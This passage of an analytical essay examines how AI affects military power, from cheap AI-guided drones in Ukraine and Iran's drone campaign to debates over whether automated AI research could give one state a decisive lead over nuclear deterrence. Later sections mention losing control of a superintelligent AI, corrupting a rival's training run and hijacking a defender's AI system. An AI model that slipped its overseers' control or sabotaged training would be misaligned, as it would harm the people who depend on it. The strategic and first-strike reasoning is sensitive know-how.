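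Ground robots have followed. CSIS found in early 2025 that Ukrainian companies had barely explored autonomous navigation for them, but by November 2026 the manufacturer Tencore was preparing to mass-produce a module for it. Militarnyi's *TENCORE's Autonomous AI KIT Module Enables Over 30% Savings in UGVs* (2026) bases the figure in its title on statistics from combat units, but Tencore has a commercial interest in such figures.

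Building a self-guiding drone does not require a frontier model. Ukrainian developers train small models on small sets of images, run them on cheap chips and borrow freely from open-source software. America's lead in large models therefore gives it little control over who can build one. Combat footage is harder to get than software. A team in Ukraine's defence ministry has built a large set of labelled military images, and approved companies can train models on parts of it inside the ministry's system.

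A weaker state can keep a lead of its own for a while. CSIS reports that an enemy can copy a drone's hardware within weeks, but encrypted software takes much longer to copy. One widely used Ukrainian system requires a PIN before each mission, so anyone who captures the drone cannot use its targeting.

AI also gives Ukraine cheap sensors. A network called Zvook covers about 20,000 square kilometres and listens for incoming drones and missiles with microphones that cost about $500 per station. Its software can tell the sound of a drone from that of cars and birds up to 4.8 kilometres away, and a warning usually appears on a shared military map within 12 seconds. Ukraine can leave many of its radars switched off until the microphones pick something up, which makes the radars harder for Russia to find. However, the system needs stations across the country, secure communications and about a week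 of recordings for each new type of drone, which a small state could manage but most armed groups could not.

### What Iran achieved with cheap weapons

Iran launched more than 2,200 missiles and 4,400 drones at countries in the region during its war with the United States. The attacks destroyed or damaged at least eight American aircraft, hit several radars and killed seven American service members. The most serious material loss was an E-3 Sentry, an early-warning aircraft worth $300 million. Only 15 remain in the American fleet, and a replacement is years away. The attacks also hit five refuelling aircraft.

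Scharre attributes the damage to the E-3 and the refuelling aircraft to missiles, not drones, and does not mention AI. A large aircraft parked at a known base is an easy target for an accurate missile, with or without AI. In July he discussed a "third missile age" in Bloomberg's *New Age of Missiles, Drones Reshapes Battlefields Around the World* (2026), which describes conventional ballistic missiles spreading at unprecedented speed. That trend explains Iran's most damaging attacks better than the spread of AI does.

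Iran's drones did more to deplete American defences. A Shahed costs about $35,000, or as little as $7,000 by some recent estimates, while a Patriot missile costs $4 million. Some interceptors are much cheaper, such as the $1,000 Ukrainian drones described in *These are Ukraine's $1,000 interceptor drones the Pentagon wants to buy* (Livingstone, 2026). The table shows what it would cost to stop 4,400 Shaheds if every interceptor hit.

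| Interceptor | Price of one | Cost of stopping 4,400 Shaheds |
|---|---|---|
| Patriot | $4 million | $17.6 billion |
| Coyote | $125,000 | $550 million |
| Merops | $15,000 | $66 million |
| Ukrainian interceptor drone | $1,000 | $4.4 million |

At $35,000 each, the 4,400 Shaheds would have cost Iran $154 million. A defender using Patriots pays more than 100 times as much as the attacker. A defender using Merops pays less than half as much as the attacker, but would pay more if a Shahed costs only $7,000.

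These ratios can mislead, because a defender should compare the price of an interceptor with the damage it prevents. Spending $4 million to save a $300 million aircraft is worthwhile. The supply of interceptors is a more serious limit. By Scharre's account, the United States used about half of its Patriot missiles in the war, and between 50% and 80% of the interceptors for THAAD, its system against ballistic missiles. Replacing them will take years. An enemy that cannot defeat a missile defence can still use up its interceptors. Cheap interceptor drones would help against Shaheds, but they cannot stop a ballistic missile.

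Livingstone reports that the United States and its allies used up billions of dollars' worth of missiles in three days and then asked Ukraine for help. The United States, the leader in frontier AI, wanted a $1,000 weapon from a country with less than a hundredth of its economic output. The American LUCAS drone, copied from an Iranian design, is another cheap weapon that spread from a weaker state to a stronger one.

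Cheap weapons have been better at denying a stronger enemy the use of an area than at taking territory from it. Iran could not stop American aircraft from striking 13,000 targets, but it kept its hold on the Strait of Hormuz. Ukraine had almost no navy, but it sank 13 Russian ships in two years with anti-ship missiles and drone boats, some costing about $300,000. It has not been able to drive out the Russian army. Denial may still be enough for a weak state that mainly wants to survive.

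### Can a large cheap force beat a small expensive one?

*How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette et al., 2026) examines how four military contests might change once human brainpower no longer limits what armed forces can do. The contests are quantity against quality, hiding against finding, central against dispersed command, and cyber offence against defence. Burdette and six colleagues at RAND call their assessment preliminary. It is based on models and history, and most of it has not yet been tested in war.

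For quantity against quality, the RAND researchers use Lanchester's square law, a model of attrition from the First World War. Suppose *A* drones fight *B* jets. Each drone destroys jets at a rate *a*, and each jet destroys drones at a rate *b*. The drones' losses at any moment are then *bB*, and the jets' losses are *aA*. It follows that *aA*² and *bB*² fall at the same speed, so the difference between them,

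*aA*² − *bB*²,

stays the same throughout the battle. The side with the larger of the two terms wins. The law squares numbers but not effectiveness, because a larger force both fires more shots and gives the enemy more targets to get through.

ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots* illustrates the study's finding with 950 simple drones against 300 advanced jets, each nine times as lethal as a drone. The drones' strength is 950², or 902,500. The jets' strength is 9 × 300², or 810,000. The drones win with about 304 left, which is the square root of the difference.

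The nine-to-one ratio comes from 1945, when Germany's Me 262, the first operational jet fighter, had roughly that advantage in quality over the American P-51 Mustang. By Lanchester's law, three Mustangs for each jet were enough to cancel it. The RAND researchers think nine to one is about the largest quality advantage anyone can expect against a capable opponent.

The result depends on how the two sides meet. The table keeps the same forces and changes only that.

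| How they fight | Winner | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone at once | Drones | 304 drones |
| The drones attack in two equal waves | Jets | 200 jets |
| One-on-one duels | Jets | 194 jets |

The square law assumes that every unit can find and shoot at an enemy, that it switches to a new target as soon as it destroys the old one, and that nobody retreats or brings in reinforcements. If a mountain range, a shortage of launchers or bad communications keeps the larger force from fighting all at once, it loses most of its advantage. Weak states and armed groups are more likely to have such problems, so they may struggle to use their numbers even when they outnumber the enemy.

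The law also does not fit a raid by Shaheds, which explode when they hit and cannot keep firing. *Drones and the Changing Character of War* (Davis, 2025) also draws on Hughes's salvo equations, which treat an attack as a single burst. A defence can stop a certain number of weapons at once, and the rest get through. For example, a base that can stop 20 drones at a time loses nothing to five separate attacks of 20 drones each. If the same 100 drones arrive together, 80 get through. AI could help an attacker most by coordinating such arrivals, although a timetable and a clock may be enough against a fixed target.

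### Who can afford the larger force?

Cheaper aircraft do not automatically help the poorer side. ScienceBlog reports the study's estimate that China's J-20, an advanced piloted fighter, would cost 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter similar to the XQ-58 Valkyrie. If two countries spend the same amount, one can therefore field 4.7 drones for each of the other's jets. Three drones are enough to match a jet that is nine times as lethal as a single drone, so the country with drones would win.

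Fighting with large numbers of drones favours the side that can afford more of them. A country with a smaller budget needs three drones for each of its rival's jets, which would cost it 64% of what the rival spent. With a tenth of the rival's budget, it would have about one drone for every two jets and would lose badly. If both sides build identical drones and one builds twice as many, the larger force wins with 87% of its drones left.

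The study's example of a cheap aircraft is American, and it advises the US military to use AI for "mass, deception, mission command, and cyber resilience". Rich states can build military equipment in large numbers when they decide to. The Pentagon has committed more than $1 billion to produce 340,000 drones by 2027, and the US Army wants at least a million by 2028. After the defence secretary made armoured vehicles a priority in Iraq and Afghanistan in 2007, the military fielded 10,000 of them in about a year and a half.

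Scharre accepts that the United States could do this again, noting that its economy is 140 times the size of Ukraine's, but he doubts that it will move quickly enough without the same sense of danger. His evidence also suggests that China, which already dominates the market for small drones, may gain the most from cheap weapons fielded in large numbers. That would reduce America's advantage, but weak states would still be at a disadvantage against strong ones.

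### Hiding, command and cyber attack

A weak state has a better chance of success with deception than with trying to match a stronger enemy's numbers. The RAND researchers describe "fog of war machines", software that would place decoys, generate fake radio traffic and move real forces when no satellite is overhead. War on the Rocks has published the same idea under the name "automated deception planners". Deceptions such as the phantom armies before D-Day depended on a few talented people, but AI could let an ordinary headquarters run one every day.

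The study supports this with a mathematical argument. Combining reports from many sensors is an NP-hard problem, which means that no known method is guaranteed to be fast in every case. But software often finds good enough answers to such problems quickly, so the argument does not prove that the hider wins. The time that analysts lose checking decoys is a stronger reason to expect the hider to win.

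The researchers expect AI to leave the balance between central and local command roughly as it is. Headquarters and frontline units each have information the other lacks, and better reasoning does not supply it. Senior officers would therefore still set the aims and let local units decide how to meet them. A force whose small units are used to deciding for themselves should cope best when jamming cuts them off from headquarters. Many armed groups already work this way, so AI gives them little that is new in how they command.

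Cyber attack has been one of the cheapest ways for a weak state to hurt a strong one. The study suggests that AI could make these attacks harder by writing code with fewer flaws. Weak states would get the safer software too, but they would lose a weapon against stronger ones. This would take years because so much old software is still in use. An attacker who takes over a defender's AI system could also gain access to the whole network.

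### What happens when the defence adapts

Cheap weapons lose some of their value as the other side learns to stop them. By September 2026 Ukraine was shooting down 55% of Russia's jet-powered drones (Zoria, 2026, *Ukraine's jet-drone kill rate just hit 55%*). At that rate, an attacker has to launch about 2.2 times as many drones to hit the same number of targets as it would if none were shot down. President Zelenskyy said that Russian internal documents showed plans to spend $12 billion on jet drones and similar weapons in 2027. Russia can afford the extra drones, but a poor state or an armed group may not be able to.

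Copying also limits the gains. CNAS (2024), a study of drones in Ukraine by Scharre's own think tank, found that neither side had gained a decisive edge, partly because each quickly adopted the other's innovations. Both armies now have cable-guided drones and are testing AI guidance, which fits that finding.

Drones also have not removed the need for people. *Ghost in the Machine* (2025) argues that when technological equals fight for survival, each keeps escalating until only large numbers of people can settle the war. In December 2024, Ukrainian forces successfully attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi, a village north of Kharkiv, with dozens of ground robots and drones and no infantry. This kept soldiers out of danger, but people still had to steer the machines from a distance. A country with a small population therefore remains at a disadvantage in a long war.

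### Have armed groups used AI?

There is very little public evidence that armed groups have used AI in combat. Scharre expects them to benefit from AI but gives no example of a group using it to find or hit a target. During the battle for Mosul in 2016 and 2017, Islamic State fighters dropped grenades from commercial quadcopters that they flew by hand. Criminals have used AI-driven tools to break into networks, but that requires no weapons, supply lines or territory.

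*Strategic Implications of Deploying Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2026) lists access to talent, data and compute among the factors that may decide which militaries are competitive. Armed groups are short of all three, and many would also struggle to supply and repair thousands of drones or to find distant targets for them.

They could get around some of these shortages by obtaining finished equipment. A guidance module already contains its trained model and runs without a data centre, and operators can learn to use it in a day or less. A state sponsor could supply an armed group with modules along with drones, as Iran has supplied drones to Russia. The group would then have AI-guided weapons without employing any AI engineers, though it would depend on its sponsor for updates as its enemy changed its camouflage and jamming. The clearest evidence that this had begun would be a guidance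 chip found in the wreckage of a drone used to attack moving vehicles.

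## Could a large enough lead become decisive?

Rivals normally erode a technological lead by copying the technology, adapting to it or adopting it faster. Some researchers and AI developers expect this to stop working once AI can do AI research. They think the first country to reach that point could get too far ahead for anyone to catch up, and gain a decisive strategic advantage. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) defines this as the ability to secure preferred outcomes "across all levers of power" and to keep that position indefinitely. The United States did not have such an advantage even when it was the only nuclear power, because it could not keep its monopoly.

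### The argument in four steps

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls this view the "dominance doctrine" and traces it through its supporters' public statements. Much of the doctrine concerns superintelligence, AI that is vastly better than people at nearly all mental work. The argument has four premises.

1. **AI automates AI research.** The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, in *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay series, called it "strikingly plausible" that AI would match human abilities in general by 2027. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, imagine 10,000 copies of an expert AI researcher, each working 100 times as fast as a person.

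2. **Progress accelerates faster than followers can copy.** Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of a few months could then be decisive. An Anthropic pitch deck predicted that companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up". Anthropic's Dario Amodei has written more cautiously that a temporary lead could become a durable one.

3. **The leader turns better AI into power.** Aschenbrenner expects superhuman hacking, billions of drones and robot factories. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that AI researchers would produce a century of technological progress in a decade.

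4. **Rivals can neither deter the leader nor stop it.** Aschenbrenner says the leader's military advantage would be "decisive even against nuclear deterrents".

Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND treat a decisive lead as one possibility governments should plan for. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Mitre (2025) told a Senate subcommittee that AI might suddenly produce a "wonder weapon", such as a cyberattack that leaves the victim unable to respond with one of its own. But he also said that, historically, adopting a technology well has mattered more than inventing it first.

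The conclusion depends on all four premises being true. Someone who gives each premise an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give the conclusion only a 41% chance. If each premise has a 50% chance, the conclusion has a 6% chance.

### Is AI already doing AI research?

The first premise has gained a lot of support in 2026. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites Anthropic's report that AI wrote over 80% of its approved code by May. Between March and August, the share of R&D work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26%.

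Besides writing code, research requires choosing which experiments to run, and AI has improved at that too. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a comparison of research decisions in which Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time, while the Claude models of 2025 had won half the time. It also cites Anthropic researchers' own estimate that the model made them about four times as productive, which it says is probably too high.

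The most useful evidence comes from METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. It spent months investigating Anthropic with deep access to the company. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises its November report. METR estimates that capabilities are improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to three times. Research done by AI probably accounts for most of the speed-up, and METR found no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further.

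Anthropic said much the same in a securities filing, where false statements can bring legal penalties. It wrote that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, roughly double the fastest pace before AI contributed much. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks METR's findings show that Anthropic has already crossed that threshold. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the investigation.

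A doubling is still far from full automation. In Cotra's simplest extrapolation, superintelligence arrives within a year, but only if the acceleration compounds. It might not compound, because experiments need chips as well as ideas. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic expects the available compute to almost entirely determine the pace if AI could fully improve itself. Research judgement could also improve more slowly than coding. *TasteVal* (2026) compares AI systems with human experts on this skill and finds that one leading forecasting model is highly sensitive to how fast the skill improves. However, each of its tasks runs on a single chip, so the results are weaker evidence about choosing experiments that occupy thousands of chips.

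### Can followers keep up with a faster leader?

When progress accelerates, a follower that stays the same number of months behind can fall rapidly further behind in capability. Gan models an 18-month period that begins when AI automates the engineering side of AI research and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, the leader needs about 15 months to get halfway and only three more to finish. A follower that stayed six months behind would trail by about 6% of the distance at the start and 71% at the end. Gan took the 18 months from a scenario, so these figures are only illustrative, but they show why Aschenbrenner thinks a few months could matter so much.

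The objection is that followers accelerate too, because a faster leader gives them more to copy and they can use open-weight models as researchers. So far the evidence supports this objection. Chinese open-weight models stayed only months behind in hacking during the year when Anthropic's progress roughly doubled. The pitch deck's prediction therefore looks wrong for now, although OpenAI's newest models are again clearly ahead.

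Supporters of the argument can reply that leaders may stop releasing their best models. A company that uses a model only for its own research gives rivals no outputs to train on. It would lose revenue, but might accept that if the model sped up its research enough. Followers would then depend on their own research and on theft, which would probably remain possible. Hendrycks and colleagues write that at most AI companies a spy would need only an unknown flaw in the messaging service Slack or in an iPhone. But a single theft would close the gap only temporarily.

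Secrecy could therefore turn a short lead into a longer one. This is plausible but has not happened yet, and it would take a large change in behaviour, since American developers have so far continued to sell access to strong models within months of building them.

### Would factories and testing slow a superintelligent planner?

A superintelligent AI could design a better submarine in a day, but a shipyard would still have to build it. The United States began building the first of its new Columbia-class missile submarines in 2020 and plans to finish it in 2031, according to *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025). Adopting AI also takes time. In an interview for *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), former US Navy secretary Richard Danzig compared a military that cannot absorb AI to a guest at a feast whose jaw is wired shut.

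The same delays could help the leader, because they also slow the defence. Pruet and colleagues ask what would happen if AI made undersea sensing advance ten times as fast from 2030. By 2040 the field would have made a century's worth of progress at the old pace, before the last of the twelve planned Columbia submarines had gone on its first deployment. The Navy would have designed them to hide from much older sensors. But the new sensors would also need factories, ships and years of trials, unless AI sped up those steps too.

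Software avoids most of these delays. Without building anything new, a leader could improve its hacking, its analysis of satellite images it already collects, and its planning for the forces it has. Pruet and colleagues describe plans that contain a trap, such as a supply route that looks attractive until several moves later. If one side's AI can reliably plan eight moves ahead and the other's only six, the first side can set traps the second cannot detect. A small improvement in planning could therefore produce a sudden jump in military options. War is less predictable than a board game, though, and a plan that depends on eight correct predictions in a row can fail for reasons no planner could foresee.

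Heavy weapons take time to manufacture and test, so the balance in them is unlikely to change overnight. Those delays are much less of a barrier to a sudden lead in cyberattack or intelligence. The question is then whether software alone could overcome a rival's nuclear weapons.

### Why a decisive lead has to defeat a second strike

A country that can retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack, known as a second-strike capability, can refuse almost any demand. The United States and South Korea together have an economy about 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, yet they have little power to make it give up anything it cares about. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment gave this example on the 80,000 Hours podcast.

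Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two levels of advantage. "Subnuclear dominance" would let a state defeat others in conventional war or cripple their infrastructure, but would leave nuclear deterrence intact. A "strategic monopoly" would remove that deterrent too, and only this level would count as decisive against China or Russia.

Winter-Levy and Lalwani see three ways an attacker could remove a rival's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons. It could destroy all of the weapons in what strategists call a splendid first strike, disable the systems that carry launch orders, or shoot down the missiles that survive. Each is hard because even a few failures would be catastrophic. A single submarine, for example, can carry as many as 200 warheads.

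The table shows the chance of finding every target for a given chance of finding each one. It assumes that the attempts are independent.

| Chance of finding each target | All of 12 submarines | All of 100 mobile launchers |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 54% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 89% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% |

Treating each submarine's chance of being found as independent is a simplification. A sensor good enough to find one submarine might find them all, which would help the attacker, but one successful countermeasure could hide many at once.

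A leader does not necessarily need certainty to be tempted. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for how much a state would have to value victory before a first strike looked worthwhile:

*V* = (*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*) / *π*.

Here *π* is the chance that the strike succeeds, *D* is the damage from retaliation if it fails, and *I* is the attacker's loss from launching the strike. Suppose *D* is 100 and *I* is 1. With a 50% chance of success, victory must be worth at least 102, which is more than the damage from retaliation. At 90% it must be worth about 12, and at 99% only about 2. Real leaders are probably much more cautious than this formula, which treats a small chance of national destruction like any other loss. But it shows how AI could make a nuclear crisis more dangerous by raising the chance of success, even if it never guaranteed a win.

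Nuclear strategists disagree about whether destroying only part of an enemy's nuclear arsenal is worth anything. Under the classic theory of mutual assured destruction, destroying 90% of Russia's weapons gains nothing, because the remaining 10% would still devastate the United States. The American government has long held instead that losing two cities is very different from losing 20.

### Submarines, mobile launchers and missile defence

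**Submarines.** Submarines are hard to find because seawater blocks radar, they have tens of millions of square miles of ocean to hide in, and modern ones are so quiet that some have collided with each other. AI could combine faint clues from sonar, magnetic sensors that detect steel hulls, and satellites that look for wakes. City St George's, a London university, expects such networks to make even the quietest submarines harder to hide. Chinese engineers claim that an AI-driven system could cut a submarine's chance of escape to 5%, according to the South China Morning Post. Even if that held at sea, the system would be only slightly more likely than not to find every submarine in a fleet of 12. Finding a submarine somewhere in an ocean is also much harder than hunting one in a known area.

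Defenders can respond by jamming sensors or playing recorded submarine sounds underwater. Russia and China can also keep their submarines in home waters, where an enemy would struggle to place sensors. Winter-Levy cites the researcher Tom Stefanick's view that missile submarines will remain reliable for at least 20 years. That forecast could prove wrong if AI speeds up physics research. Pruet and colleagues give the example of superconductors that work at higher temperatures, which would make very sensitive magnetic sensors easier to use at sea, but nobody has confirmed such a breakthrough.

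Russia and China also have mobile launchers, large trucks that carry nuclear missiles, and these are probably more vulnerable than submarines. AI is already good at searching satellite images for vehicles. Most published studies assume that attackers would bombard a small area with nuclear weapons, so they would not need a launcher's exact location. But defenders can respond without having the best AI. They can cheaply use decoys, put nets over roads, and move launchers at night or under cloud, and in a crisis they could also attack the satellites.

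**Missile defence.** Aschenbrenner imagines robot factories building thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. A defender today has less than half an hour to track hundreds of missiles and tell warheads from decoys. Winter-Levy says Washington is discussing a system that could cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years and might stop North Korea's missiles, but not Russia's. AI could improve tracking, although rivals would try to hide or falsify the test data it needs for training. Very cheap interceptors would make defence more affordable, but decoys would become cheaper too. An enemy could also bypass the defences with a nuclear torpedo or a smuggled bomb.

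**Command systems.** A cyberattack on launch orders is the most plausible route, because AI is improving quickly at hacking and the attack needs no new hardware. It might delay retaliation long enough for other attacks to succeed. But nuclear powers use several separate networks, and some of their bunkers are 700 metres underground. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister with instructions in case the government is destroyed. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to retaliate even if its leaders were dead.

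An attacker also has no safe way to rehearse. Probing the real command network could look like the start of a war, and a simulation is only as accurate as the attacker's knowledge of a very secret system. An AI system might appear to have found every Chinese weapon, but a president who acted on that result would risk the destruction of American cities if it were wrong.

Winter-Levy and Lalwani conclude that deterrence will probably survive unless AI improves faster than states can respond. For part of the Cold War, the American navy was unusually good at tracking Soviet submarines because Moscow was slow to adapt. A sudden improvement in analysing existing intelligence could create a similar temporary advantage, and a rival might not notice it, though it would notice millions of new ocean sensors. *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* argues more confidently that AI-assisted research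 could make a disarming strike practical. But such a strike would have to succeed against submarines, launchers, bunkers and countermeasures at the same time, so Winter-Levy and Lalwani's conclusion is more convincing for now.

Deterrence could survive but become more dangerous. A government that fears a first strike may build more warheads, drive its launchers faster or let junior officers order a launch. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that shorter decision times might prompt governments to delegate launch decisions to AI. The leading country's advantage would then expose it to more accidents.

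### Why a race could defeat its own purpose

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept the dominance argument's assumptions and use them to argue against it. They say superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage only if it increased military power too quickly for rivals to keep pace or intervene, and also undermined nuclear deterrence.

If rivals know that both conditions hold, they have strong reason to treat the project as a threat to their survival, and they might attack data centres or chip factories before it finishes. Good security makes the problem worse, because rivals who cannot steal the research have more reason to attack. If security is weak enough for spies to steal it, rivals keep up and the leader gains nothing decisive. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to avoid this dilemma: rivals have not noticed, the leader can hide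 the project, or rivals think they can win. In the first case there is no race to win. In the second, the leader is unlikely to be able to hide something that needs so many chips and so much electricity. In the third, the race is too close to leave time for safety.

Winning would bring two further dangers. Very rapid progress leaves little time to learn how to control the AI, and losing control of an AI that can defeat every army would be a disaster for its owner too. Even if the AI stayed under control, it would give a few people overwhelming power over their own country, so an American victory could end American democracy, which it was meant to protect.

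Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back as long as it expects the other to do the same. In their example, each side gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than an 11% chance that its rival will hold back.

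The result depends a lot on what racing alone is worth. If it is worth 9 instead of 2, the state needs to be at least 50% sure that its rival won't race. If it is worth more than 10, racing is always better, and the trust dilemma becomes the prisoner's dilemma that supporters of a race have in mind. Someone who expects to keep control of the AI and trusts their own government with it will choose a high number. Katzke and Futerman give good reasons for a low one, but nobody can measure the true value.

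Restraint also needs verification, which Gan finds becomes harder with time because both sides keep adding chips during a pause, so a cheater could advance faster each month. In Gan's main example, an agreement to pause stops being worth keeping after about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends that to about 32 months. These figures depend on assumed payoffs, but any agreement that limited research but not chips would face the same problem.

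### Would rivals sabotage the leader?

Hendrycks and colleagues think the threat of attack could keep the peace. Under what they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with mutual assured destruction, a state that tries to monopolise superintelligence should expect rivals to disable its project. The rivals could start by spying, then secretly corrupt a training run, openly launch a cyberattack on a data centre's cooling or power, and finally bomb the data centre.

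Data centres would be difficult to protect from sabotage. Building one deep underground would take three to five times as long as usual and would not stop hackers or a disloyal employee. To prevent a wider war, Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to agree on what each kind of sabotage means, build large data centres far from cities, and allow inspections so that nobody attacks ordinary commercial services.

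A rival's main problem is knowing when to act. AI research has accelerated gradually, at companies that also serve millions of customers, without an unmistakable event like a nuclear launch. Pruet and colleagues list as an open question whether AI will make major discoveries inside a data centre with almost nothing visible from outside. A rival that acts too early attacks a civilian business and risks an unnecessary war. If it waits too long, the leader may already have the weapon or copies of the model elsewhere. Governments could disagree over evidence such as METR's finding of a twofold acceleration.

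Hendrycks and colleagues could reply that the leader only has to fear sabotage, and that inspections would reduce the uncertainty. They admit that setting thresholds is an open problem and do not expect the standoff to last decades. Katzke and Futerman draw the opposite conclusion from the same facts. A government that thinks it can keep an attack small may be more willing to launch one, and may misjudge how the other side will respond.

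The credibility of this threat also depends on how fast AI improves. Pruet and colleagues explain that if progress is gradual, a weaker state loses more by attacking than by waiting. Sabotage becomes attractive only when the weaker state expects a sudden and permanent defeat. The threat is therefore least credible when progress is gradual, which is also when it is least needed.

### Is falling behind worse?

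Even without war, a country could win the race and be less secure. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, criticises the belief that governments must give up safety rules to stay ahead, and says that doing so won't bring the three benefits its supporters promise. The first is a durable lead, but the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9% to 2% in 13 months. The second is faster innovation, but clear rules can attract investment and reduce uncertainty. The third is security, but unsafe models help hackers and people who want biological weapons, and later increase the risk of losing control of AI.

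The first point is weaker than it looks, because public tests tend to understate the gap and automated research might make later leads last longer. The third point is stronger, because a dangerous model can harm the country that built it whether or not that country is ahead.

Supporters of racing reply that an authoritarian rival would be worse. OpenAI has warned the American government of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". Katzke and Futerman show how such reasoning can lead a rational state to gamble. Suppose the state sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, but a 20% chance that China will build one if the state holds back. If it considers both outcomes equally disastrous, it will build superintelligence.

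That reply is reasonable if the rival is close, would not stop under any agreement, and could turn its lead into domination. It does not justify abandoning every safeguard. A country with a six-month lead that spends one month on safety tests is still five months ahead. The reply also omits the effect of racing on the rival's behaviour. A 20% chance that China builds superintelligence may rise once China sees America trying to build it.

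### What would show that a lead is becoming decisive?

The clearest early sign against gradual erosion would be an American lead that keeps growing through two or three generations of models. If the open-weight gap on the Epoch Capabilities Index grew from about eight points to 20 and kept widening, and private tests showed the same pattern, copying would no longer be keeping up. Researchers would also need to rule out a simpler cause, such as tighter chip controls. Faster research at one company would not be enough to overturn the expectation of gradual erosion, because both countries could speed up together.

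METR or a similar group should also find that the acceleration continues when compute stays the same, and that AI chooses most research directions as well as writing the code. If progress at Anthropic stayed at about twice its old pace through 2027, the simplest extrapolations would be wrong.

The next signs would show the lead turning into military advantage. More than once, an AI-designed sensor or weapon would have to go from idea to regular use in a year or two, in a field where this used to take ten. In cyber operations, the equivalent would be a model that repeatedly takes over well-defended networks monitored by skilled people, faster than defenders with last year's model can repair them.

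The loss of a second-strike capability would be the hardest to see, because the leader would keep it secret. Outsiders could watch for nuclear powers rushing to build launchers, changing submarine patrols or giving officers more authority to fire. Those moves would show fear of an American breakthrough, but the fear could be mistaken. A much stronger sign would be Russia or China giving in on something it had always been willing to risk nuclear war over, with American AI as the only explanation.
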